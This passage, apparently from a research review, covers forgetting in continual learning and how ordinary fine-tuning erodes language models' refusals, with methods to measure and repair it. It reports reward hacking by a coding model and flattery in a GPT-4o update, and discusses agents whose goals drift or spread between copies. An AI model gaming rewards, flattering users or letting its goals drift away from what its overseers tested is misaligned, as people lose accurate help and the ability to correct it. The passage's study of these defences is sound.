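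In practice, developers can only estimate which directions to protect. *PLATE* also proves, under an assumption about curvature, that imperfect protection always leaves some worst-case forgetting. The minimum amount grows with the square of the largest effect that a permitted update of a given size can have on old outputs, so halving that effect cuts the minimum to a quarter.

### A limit on how far the weights move

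Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, control forgetting through the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. STABLE limits the distance between the current weights *w* and the weights *w*₀ at the start of the update. Each step uses the gradient

*g*(new) + 2*λ*(*w* − *w*₀),

where the second part pulls the weights back towards their starting point. Like the multipliers described earlier, *λ* rises when the distance goes over its limit (here by more than 5%) and shrinks when it falls more than 5% below. The pull is therefore strong early in an update, when the stability gap opens, and relaxes afterwards. STABLE sets its limit from the size of the steps during the first task, which leaves more room to learn than the zero-movement limit in the robot test.

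The team proves a guarantee for classifiers that choose the class with the highest score. If moving the weights by a distance *d* changes each score by at most *C* × *d*, the correct class's lead over its nearest rival shrinks by at most 2 × *C* × *d*. With *C* = 2 and *d* = 0.1, every old example with a lead above 0.4 is still classified correctly.

The main tests used a pretrained image model with LoRA. In one, the model learned 200 image classes in either 10 or 100 successive tasks. The table gives its final accuracy averaged over all tasks, with Adam, a standard optimiser, for comparison.

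| Method | 10 tasks, Adam | 10 tasks, STABLE | 100 tasks, Adam | 100 tasks, STABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | not reported | 75.74% | 0.66% | 73.12% |
| With EWC | 59.95% | 75.95% | 0.62% | 71.57% |
| With distillation (LwF) | 71.74% | 75.76% | 0.44% | 66.24% |
| With replay (2,000 examples) | 73.55% | 76.84% | 62.94% | 75.79% |

EWC and distillation worked to some degree over 10 tasks but failed completely over 100. Replay was the only method that still worked over 100 tasks without STABLE, and combining replay with STABLE worked best. LoRA trained on all the classes at once reached 79.85%, which was 6.7 points higher than STABLE alone. That gap includes both forgetting and reduced learning.

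A fixed pull towards the old weights did worse than STABLE. At the best strength the team found for a second set of images, it reached 56.38% on that set, against 62.34% for STABLE. The same strength gave only 38.84% on the 100-task series. Some of STABLE's advantage over plain Adam may come from the smaller batches used in its LoRA runs on that series. Li, Coppola and colleagues tested image models and models that match images to text, with most weights frozen. They did not test text generation or full fine-tuning.

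The starting point *w*₀ also moves with every update, so small losses can still add up. In one run, average forgetting was 4.15% after 10 tasks, 8.63% after 50 and 9.88% after 100.

### Restricting which weights can change

The 0.66% in the table shows that LoRA alone does not prevent forgetting. PLATE, a variant of LoRA, chooses where the changes go and needs no old data. Before training, it finds units in each layer whose weights nearly duplicate those of other units, and allows only their outputs to change. From the remaining weights, it estimates which input directions the old skills use most and blocks changes along them. Training then adjusts only a small grid of numbers linking the permitted inputs to the permitted outputs. A trained network's weights tend to line up with patterns in its training data, so PLATE can use the weights in place of data the developer doesn't have.

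*PLATE* reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on examples of step-by-step reasoning. LoRA and PLATE both raised the model's maths score by about 13 points. LoRA lowered its score on a test of following instructions by about 16 points, while PLATE barely changed it. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, blocking random input directions instead of the estimated ones raised forgetting from 0.20% to between 1.5% and 2.4%, so most of the protection comes from the choice of directions.

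PLATE sacrifices the most new learning when few parameters are trainable. In that setting, LoRA learned more than PLATE on another language model, OLMo-2-7B. Plain LoRA can also be enough when the old and new tasks are similar. In a test that moved from sorting news articles to judging film reviews, the smallest version of LoRA forgot nothing. The main experiments cover only one update after the original training, so they provide little evidence of how PLATE would perform over dozens.

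### Learning from the model's own output

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce answers from an outside source. On-policy reinforcement learning takes answers from the current model, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor*. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. They repeated the training with different settings, producing dozens of models. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, performance on unrelated tests hardly changed. When supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task, performance on the unrelated tests fell substantially. The difference between the methods was largest in maths.

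Their explanation is that many different models can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original. They measured closeness as the KL divergence between the original and updated models on the new task's inputs, which requires no old data. They then trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured what it forgot about pictures of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Results from both training methods fell on a single curve, and KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for language models.

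An experiment with hand-picked labels gives stronger evidence than the correlation. Suppose any even digit counts as correct for an image of a 4, and the network predicts 60% "4", 20% "8" and 20% "7". The closest fully correct prediction is 75% "4" and 25% "8", whereas training the network to answer "0" for every even digit would move it much further from its original prediction. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the closest correct labels, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original model therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

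In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Many reinforcement learning methods explicitly penalize KL divergence, but removing the penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The protection came mainly from training on the model's own current output. Supervised training got much of the same benefit when the team generated new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data, but generating them only once, from the original model, was not enough.

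Reinforcement learning has trouble teaching things the model almost never produces. If the model gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts have only a 6% chance of including a correct answer to reward. Supervised training can supply that answer directly, and in Chen and colleagues' tests it sometimes improved instruction-following more but caused more forgetting. Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score answers. Both studies trained on one new task at a time, so neither shows that reinforcement learning's advantage lasts through a long series of updates like Cursor's. A low KL divergence on the new task is an easily measured early sign that an update is safe for old skills, but a developer still has to test those skills.

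### When the most damaging update comes first

In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on planners, the models that choose a self-driving car's path. They updated two planners on seven groups of scenarios from real driving logs, one group at a time and in different orders, and then ran the updated planners in simulation.

For one of them, Diffusion Planner, a single update, trained on data from a group labelled "stationary", caused most of the damage. When this update came last and only small added layers (adapters) were trainable, the planner's average path error on the other six groups rose by about 8 metres. Its driving score, where higher is better, fell from 0.823 before the seven updates to 0.318 after them. The final score was 0.828 with replay and 0.832 with gradient projection. Replay removed 98.8% of the damage from the stationary update,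 and gradient projection removed 97.1%.

When the stationary update came first, neither method helped, and the error rose by 9.3 metres. Both methods took effect only at the second update, because they protected the groups the planner had learned during the series and stored nothing from its original training. A developer can avoid this gap by saving old examples or protected directions before the first update. Later updates repaired much of the harm, so anyone checking only the final score would have missed it. The rise in error may partly reflect how the team trained the planner, since they did not average the weights over training steps as its original developers had.

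Adapters alone gave no protection, and on the stationary update they did 1.75 to 2.02 times as much damage to the other groups as full fine-tuning did. Projection corrected the gradient, but the optimiser then rescaled each weight's step, and in one run about 10% of the change to some adapter weights still fell in protected directions. Replay kept 512 examples from each completed group and increased the number of examples processed by 19%.

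The other planner, PlanTF, declined without a single collapse. Its score fell from 0.528 to 0.454 with replay, 0.406 with projection and 0.258 with full fine-tuning. On average, its driving had already worsened by the time it finished learning each group, and it changed little afterwards. A measure that counts only losses after a task has been learned therefore showed no detectable forgetting, even though the planner had become clearly worse than the incumbent.

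None of the methods in the main experiments produced a planner that drove measurably better than the incumbent. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, even Diffusion Planner scored only 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, against 0.851 for the incumbent. Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss, raising PlanTF's score with full fine-tuning from 0.258 to 0.480, but that was still below the 0.528 it scored before any update.

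## How harmless updates weaken safety behaviour

Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and an update can erode that skill like any other. Training data for a new task rarely include harmful requests, so nothing rewards the model for continuing to refuse them. Most examples pair a request with a helpful answer, which rewards the model for doing whatever users ask.

Ordinary updates can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that a leading language model complied with harmful requests more often after they fine-tuned it on an ordinary set of instructions and answers. Others have since found the same in several families of open models, according to Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*.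 Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety behaviour. People can also remove refusals on purpose by training a model on harmful examples.

A model may acquire dangerous knowledge in pretraining, and its refusals then keep users from reaching it. A lower refusal rate after an update therefore does not mean that the model has learned anything dangerous from the update.

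### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" usually continues as an answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal in 99% of its replies to harmful requests and never gives harmful help in those replies, but does so in 90% of replies that open any other way. It then gives harmful help in 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of replies. If an update lowers the share of refusing openings to 60%, that rate rises to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, even though the model continues from each kind of opening as it did before.

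Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. If so, an update could do a lot of harm by disturbing only a small part of the network. The evidence is mixed, because a 2025 study by Ponkshe and colleagues, cited by Seth and colleagues, found that changes affecting safety and changes affecting ability do not separate neatly. If that is right, a developer can't protect safety simply by keeping updates away from a few directions.

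The two explanations are compatible, since a few weights could control how replies begin. Other researchers emphasise how similar the new data are to the safety training data, or argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which used far more text.

### The curvature account

The idea that few weights matter leaves a puzzle. If 1,000 directions affect safety in a model with 3 billion weights, a random update puts on average only one three-millionth of its squared length into them. Yet harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals. Springer and colleagues propose that training may start in a harmless direction and then curve towards the sensitive ones. They call the circumstances in which this happens the alignment instability condition, which has three parts:

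1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions contain nearly all the curvature of the safety loss (the fall in the log probability of ideal safe replies), and the curvature in each is at least *λ*.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, the new task's gradient has almost no component in those directions. Its size there is at most *ε*.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards those directions at a rate of at least *γ*, giving more weight to directions with more curvature.

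A model with two weights, *u* and *s*, shows how this works. Both start at zero, only *s* affects safety, and the loss on the new task is −*u* − *us*. At the start, increasing *u* lowers this loss and changing *s* does nothing, so the first step changes only *u*. Once *u* is above zero, increasing *s* lowers the loss too, and training starts to increase it. After a short training time *t* (the number of steps times the step size), *u* is about *t* and *s* is about *t*²/2. If the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along *s*, it rises to

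½ × 100 × (*t*²/2)² = 12.5*t*⁴.

The damage is 0.00125 at training time *t* = 0.1, 0.02 at *t* = 0.2 and 0.32 at *t* = 0.4. Each doubling of training time multiplies the damage by 16, which could explain why refusals sometimes hold for a while and then fail quickly.

Springer and colleagues prove more generally that, under the condition, movement in the sensitive directions is at least about *γt*²/2 − *εt*, and the safety loss grows with the square of that movement. A method that checks the gradient only at the start would therefore miss the problem. In the two-weight example, blocking changes to *s* at every step would still work, but Springer and colleagues argue that in a real network the sensitive directions also turn as the weights change, so a method has to keep tracking them.

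Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but their proof shows this only under several assumptions. All three parts of the condition must hold. The original model must already give exactly the ideal distribution of safe replies, although they say a weaker assumption is enough. Training must follow the new task's gradient in very small steps, and the result covers only a short time from the start. Their bound on the damage also subtracts an error that can grow with the cube of the distance moved. Over short times, a cubic error can be larger than a fourth-power effect, so the law holds only if that error is also small. Mixing safety examples into the training data changes the gradient, so the condition may no longer hold.

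The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues found the concentrated curvature that the first part requires. The coupling in the third part is central to the theory, but measuring it takes too much computation, so they instead calculated how far each finished update had moved the weights in sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this score mostly separated harmless data from data that damaged safety, but it did not with LoRA.

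They also had another model rate the harmfulness of replies to 520 harmful requests, from 1 (safe) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogues with summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
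| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Training on 100 maths problems made the Qwen model much more harmful, but training the Llama model on them with LoRA left it as safe as before. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA results for Llama don't fit that claim.

### How much safety changes in practice

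Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing safety drift. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned four open models with LoRA, using one pass through ordinary data from up to five fields. They then measured each model's average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts. The table gives each model's original rate and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Original refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
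|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but the size of the fall is hard to predict. Training on code removed most of one model's refusals and hardly affected another's. Training on maths did little damage here but a lot to the smaller Qwen model in the previous table. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Results also depend on the test. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, a similar set.

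In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors to make a clinical assistant. Its accuracy on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. A developer who tested only medical knowledge would have missed this loss of safety. The model did not always give harmful help when it failed to refuse, though. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs without leaving a record, it repeated a stock sentence about regulations.

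General safety tests can also miss a decline in safety in a specialised product. Seth and colleagues trained another model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts that invited it to break fair-lending rules, the share of replies that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The model refused only 8.3% of those prompts before the update and none afterwards.

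Medical training doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general models. Seven of these broke medical ethics less often than their general counterparts. The medical versions' average violation rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.45). The UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The small version of Google's MedGemma was less safe, and the large version was safer.

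These results are weaker evidence about updates than a controlled experiment would be. They compare published models, so the differences reflect everything each developer did, including any safety training. Also, the Llama models, which many of the medical models were built on, already broke the rules in about 81% of cases on average, so the medical versions could not do much worse.

Fine-tuning can also make a clinical model less reliable without affecting its refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version trained on medical dialogues and exam questions. In one test, patients' accounts contradicted the clinical findings. For example, a patient denied drinking but had blood results that pointed to alcohol damage. The original model had got 33 judgments right when the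 cases were presented plainly, but it abandoned 9 of them in this test. The medical version abandoned 14 of the 28 it had got right.

Another test used pairs of cases that differed in the patient's age, sex and home but not in the illness. The facts that the model picked out differed substantially in 6 of 40 pairs before medical training and in 13 afterwards. This could be a sign of harm to particular groups, but chance could also explain the difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.11). Shen and colleagues write that the medical version did worse on every measure, but it did slightly better at extracting facts from emotional accounts, although both versions did this very poorly. The study compared only one pair of models, with 40 cases per test, so it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how often they occur.

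### How drift builds up within one update

Wang and colleagues tracked a model's weights throughout fine-tuning to see when it lost its safety behaviour. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful examples and used the change in its weights to define a "danger" direction. They defined a "safety" direction in the same way, using safety training. Then they fine-tuned the original model on ordinary instructions and measured how far its weights moved in each direction.

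As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 instructions, it moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. Its safety score, from an automatic rating of its replies, fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The same general pattern appeared in three models and two datasets, though in one case the score declined more evenly.

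Wang and colleagues saw a late collapse like the one in the curvature account, but they also saw rapid early movement in the danger direction. In the curvature account, the weights barely enter the sensitive directions at first. This difference doesn't refute the theory, because the two studies define their directions differently. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a model's refusals fail only after its weights have moved a certain amount.

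Some training examples do much more damage than others. To find them, Wang and colleagues calculate how one training step on an example would change the weights in each part of the network, and scale each change to the same length. With *v*(*m*) for the scaled change in part *m*, and *d*(*m*) and *s*(*m*) for the danger and safety directions there, the example's risk score is

Σ [*v*(*m*) · *d*(*m*) − *v*(*m*) · *s*(*m*)],

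where the sum runs over all the parts. A high score means that the example pushes the model towards the harmful version and away from the safe one.

They ranked the examples in each dataset by score, took five groups of 1,000, from the highest-scoring to the lowest-scoring, and trained a separate model on each group. The table gives the share of harmful questions that Qwen3-8B answered harmfully after training on one of the datasets.

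| Risk group | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Highest | 71.27% |
| Second | 29.45% |
| Middle | 10.18% |
| Fourth | 7.27% |
| Lowest | 2.55% |

The order was correct in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. An automatic safety rating got it right in only 1 of 6, which suggests that the riskiest examples often don't look unsafe. A developer can also calculate scores on a small model and use them for a larger one. With scores from the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the highest-risk group led to 28.91% harmful answers in a 32-billion-weight model, and the lowest-risk group led to 2.00%.

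Before using the method, a developer has to train both a harmful and a safer version of the model, then calculate the scores from weights at which safety is especially sensitive to change. When the scores were not limited to those weights, the model trained on the highest-risk group gave only 38.36% harmful answers. Wang and colleagues trained only on groups sorted by risk, so they did not show how much safety a developer would preserve by removing the riskiest examples from a normal mixture.

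### Whether drift accumulates over several updates

In principle, equal updates could do increasing damage. In the earlier example, moving the weights 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 added 0.5 to the loss. If each update moves them another 0.1 in the same direction, the total increase is 2.0 after two updates and 4.5 after three. The third update adds 2.5, five times as much as the first, so a developer who saw little harm from the first could badly underestimate the harm from the third. Damage from updates in unrelated directions would add up more slowly, and an update in the opposite direction would undo some of it.

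The experiments described above fine-tune each model only once, so they don't show how repeated updates affect safety. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who varied the amount of data in a single run. The final safety score was 3.8 with 3,000 examples and −0.3 with 50,000. But fifty updates of 1,000 examples might affect safety differently from one run on 50,000, because the data change between updates and the developer can test and repair the model each time. Seth and colleagues describe the effect of repeated fine-tuning on a repaired model as an open question. Until repeated updates are tested, developers have no good basis for assuming that safety drift levels off.

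### Learning from user approval

Training on users' reactions can also reward unsafe behaviour, as in the CodeBot thought experiment. A criminal who gets exploit code is as pleased as a security researcher who does, so their approval doesn't show whether the code will harm people outside the conversation.

There is evidence that such rewards can change behaviour in unwanted ways. Cursor's coding model learned to avoid penalties by asking unnecessary questions, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. Neither case shows that ordinary approval training makes a model comply with dangerous requests. It plausibly could, but whether it does depends on what else the reward includes.

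Evidence about finished models is harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-5 abandoned 9 of 33 correct judgments when a patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, and they suggest that training on human preferences had made it too agreeable. But they had no version of GPT-5 without that training for comparison, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B also abandoned 9.

### Whether an agent's goals could change in use

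An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, often with little supervision. The online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that if agents keep learning while in use, their goals could change as well as what they refuse to do. It describes three ways this might happen, some better supported by evidence than others.

Developers could lose control over what the agent learns from. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever job it is doing, and some jobs reward bad behaviour too. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour. There is some experimental evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. In tests by Springer and colleagues, training on risky financial advice made both models much more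 willing to answer unrelated harmful requests. For Llama with LoRA, this training did almost as much damage as training on openly harmful examples. An agent that learned from bad advice at work might change in a similar way, although the models in these tests learned from a prepared dataset.

An agent could also revise its goals by thinking about them. It might notice that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being honest and decide that one always comes first. Or it might replace many specific values with one simple principle that has extreme consequences, which the essay calls value systematisation. Although an agent could plan how to reach a goal without questioning the goal itself, the essay argues that planning already involves asking whether smaller goals are worth pursuing, and that this habit could spread to larger ones. In a system without memory, such conclusions disappear when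 the conversation ends, but a learning agent could keep them. This is an argument about what capable agents would find useful, and the essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree.

Finally, goals could spread between copies of an agent that share a memory or weight updates. A copy that wanted lasting influence would have more reason than other copies to pass on its goal, so the most dangerous goals might spread best. The essay gives only indirect examples, in which some chatbot personas encouraged users to post text online that helps other people bring up the same persona. These examples show that a persona can spread with human help, but not that goals pass between agents through their weights.

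All three risks depend on how the agent learns. They are greatest when there is no limit on how far updates can change the agent from the version its developer tested, and when nobody can read what it has learned. Lessons stored as text, like the memory items described earlier, are easier to undo than changes to weights, but they are also easier for an agent to copy. The essay also expresses hope that better character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values and habits, will make the model's goals harder to change.

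## Keeping or restoring safety behaviour

A developer can try to preserve a model's refusals by choosing safer training data, changing the training method, or repairing the model afterwards. Most tests of these methods measure how often the model complies with harmful requests, with another AI model judging whether each reply is harmful.

### Choosing safer training data

Wang and colleagues' risk score requires a developer to train a harmful version of the model first. The method that Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* needs only the new task's data and the size of each example's gradient. A large gradient means that the model's own answer would differ a lot from the one in the data. They suspect that training on these examples undoes some of the changes made by safety training.

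The method selects examples from each batch during training. It first drops those whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average, which leaves about 68%. It then calculates the gradients of the remaining examples and trains on those whose gradient size is closest to the median, keeping 20% of the original batch.

They used LoRA to train three models on four datasets in sequence: general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the rate of compliance with harmful AdvBench requests, averaged over the four stages. Orthogonal LoRA is a variant that keeps each task's changes at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

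| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Orthogonal LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Random 20% of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Medium-gradient 20% | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection also helped, so part of the improvement comes from training on less data. For Llama, that part is almost half. Average task accuracy rose by 1.8 points for Qwen2.5 and 3.9 for Qwen3, and hardly changed for Llama. The extra gradient calculations made training take 1.5 times as long. Choosing the smallest gradients instead of medium ones lowered harmful compliance further, to between 3.0% and 13.3%, but reduced task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

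Limiting the size of each training step did much less, leaving Qwen2.5 at 31.2%, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than step size. The high-gradient examples had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens against 54.6 for the medium group. Many were classification or factual questions that the model would have answered at greater length. Bach and colleagues conclude that filtering them raises no fairness concern, but they compared answer lengths and types of task, not groups of people. Text in a dialect the model handles poorly could also produce a high loss, so a developer should check whose examples the filter removes.

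This experiment covers a sequence of updates, but an average over four stages doesn't show whether safety got worse with each update. Llama's rate averaged 18.3% but varied widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. In two other task orders, the method brought Llama's rate down to 1.0% and 0.8%, compared with 7.8% and 15.5% for random selection.

*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) selects all the data before training starts. The developer supplies a large pool of candidate examples, a small set of high-quality examples of the new task, and reference prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. These could be harmful requests that the model now refuses.

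The method first works out an ideal small change in the weights, Δ, which lowers the new task's loss as much as possible while keeping

½ × Δ · *F*Δ ≤ *ρ*.

Here *F* is the Fisher information on the reference prompts, as in EWC but including how weights interact. For small changes, the left side approximates the KL divergence between incumbent and candidate on those prompts, so *ρ* acts as a budget for drift. A second limit restricts the overall size of Δ. If the weights do not interact and both limits restrict the update, each weight moves in proportion to

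−*g*(*i*) / [*F*(*i*) + *α*],

where *g* is the new task's gradient and *α* depends on the budget. Take two weights with equal gradients, Fisher information of 99 and 1, and *α* = 1. The second weight moves 50 times as far as the first. The method then adds examples one at a time, looking for a set whose average gradient comes close to producing this ideal change.

The budget also limits how much more likely bad replies can become. If the average KL divergence on the reference prompts is *D*, the average probability of any chosen set of bad replies can rise by at most √(*D*/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a rise of up to 10 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 1 point requires a divergence of 0.0002.

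Jung and colleagues tested the method on coding, medical questions, emotional-support conversations and instruction following. They report less drift on the reference prompts than with other selection methods, and competitive performance on the new tasks. But the budget applies to the ideal change, and actual training on the selected examples may exceed it. The method also relies on gradients from the start of training. If Springer and colleagues are right that training can later curve towards safety-sensitive directions, those gradients will not show it.

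### Protecting refusals during training

Another approach is to treat safety as an old task that the model must not forget. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on film reviews, school maths or code, using six continual-learning methods.

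The most reliable was dark experience replay (DER), which combines replay with distillation. Before the update, the developer runs the incumbent on some harmful prompts and stores the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. Training then minimises

(loss on new data) + *λ* × [average squared difference between current and stored scores].

The team used one stored safety example for every 20 new training examples, which came to 250 stored examples for maths and 500 for code. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. A-GEM is a form of gradient projection that uses stored examples, and Refresh Learning adds a brief unlearning step to replay.

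| Method | Harmful compliance after maths | Maths score | Harmful compliance after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Distillation (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

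The three methods that stored safety examples almost eliminated harmful compliance, but lowered scores by up to 2.8 points on maths and 1.8 on code. Refresh Learning also lost 8.1 points on film reviews. EWC protected safety poorly after maths training and lost more than half of the code score.

The team then made 10% of the new data harmful. After maths training, harmful compliance was 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER. With 30% harmful data, DER still kept it to 4.8%. The distillation figures are harder to trust because, on each of the three tasks, harmful compliance was the same to one decimal place with clean data and with 10% harmful data, which would be a surprising coincidence. With 20% harmful data, the rate after maths training rose to 55.6%.

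DER needs few examples. With 50 stored prompts instead of 250, harmful compliance was 3.5% after training on maths data that was 10% harmful. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could therefore collect some harmful prompts and record the model's scores on them itself. It might get weaker protection than Alssum and colleagues did, because their stored examples came from the same dataset that had taught the model to refuse. The company could also keep the same stored scores through many updates, giving every candidate the same reference, but the experiments cover only one update.

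Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, limit changes in activations, the numbers that units pass to one another, as well as in weights. Before its units respond, a layer multiplies its input by its weights. The change in that product is roughly

(old weights × change in input) + (change in weights × old input).

To limit the first part, they train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They pick the 100 features most closely tied to refusal and penalise any change in them on harmful prompts. To limit the second part, they run the incumbent on harmful prompts and record the inputs to one weight matrix in each protected layer. During training, they block weight changes along the directions that those inputs use most.

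They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, fully fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples of film reviews, news or school maths. The table shows results averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | Harmful compliance, ordinary | Harmful compliance, both limits | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 10.8% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 9.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
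| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 10.1% | 90.7% | 91.6% |

On one graphics processor, training the autoencoder took 6.5 hours and finding the directions to block took 18 minutes. Each pass through the data then took less than 10% longer than usual. Peng and colleagues treat the preparation as a one-time step because every run starts from the same model. In a series of updates, the starting model changes each time, so a developer might have to repeat the preparation.

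Peng and colleagues argue that neither the weight limit nor the activation limit is enough alone, but their results are mixed. In a separate comparison, harmful compliance for Llama-3-8B was 17.1% with only the weight limit, 19.0% with only the activation limit and 10.9% with both. For Mistral-7B, the weight limit alone was safer than both together (19.3% against 23.8%), although task accuracy was 4 points lower. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because a layer's input for a given prompt changes only if weights in earlier layers change. A strict enough limit on all the weights would therefore control both parts of the formula. The activation limit is useful because the method leaves many weights unrestricted.

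### Repairing a finished model

The methods described so far require control of the training run. SafeTune, by Seth and colleagues, also includes repairs for finished models. The quickest repairs change the weights directly and take seconds, but the developer needs earlier versions of the model for reference.

The simplest repair adds back a safety direction. The developer subtracts the weights of a model without a round of safety training from those of the same model with it, and adds a multiple *c* of the difference to the updated model:

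repaired weights = updated weights + *c* × (weights with safety training − weights without it).

Suppose safety training raised a weight from 0.5 to 0.8, and an update then lowered it to 0.6. The safety direction for this weight is 0.3, so a repair with *c* = 0.5 raises it to 0.75. But the update may have lowered the weight to learn the new task, in which case the repair also undoes part of that learning.

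Other repairs change only certain layers, units or circuits. SafeMERGE compares the changes made by the new task with those made by safety training in each layer, and merges the two only in selected layers. Seth and colleagues point out that narrower repairs depend more on correctly locating the weights responsible for safety. The previous section described evidence that these weights may not be neatly separable from the rest.

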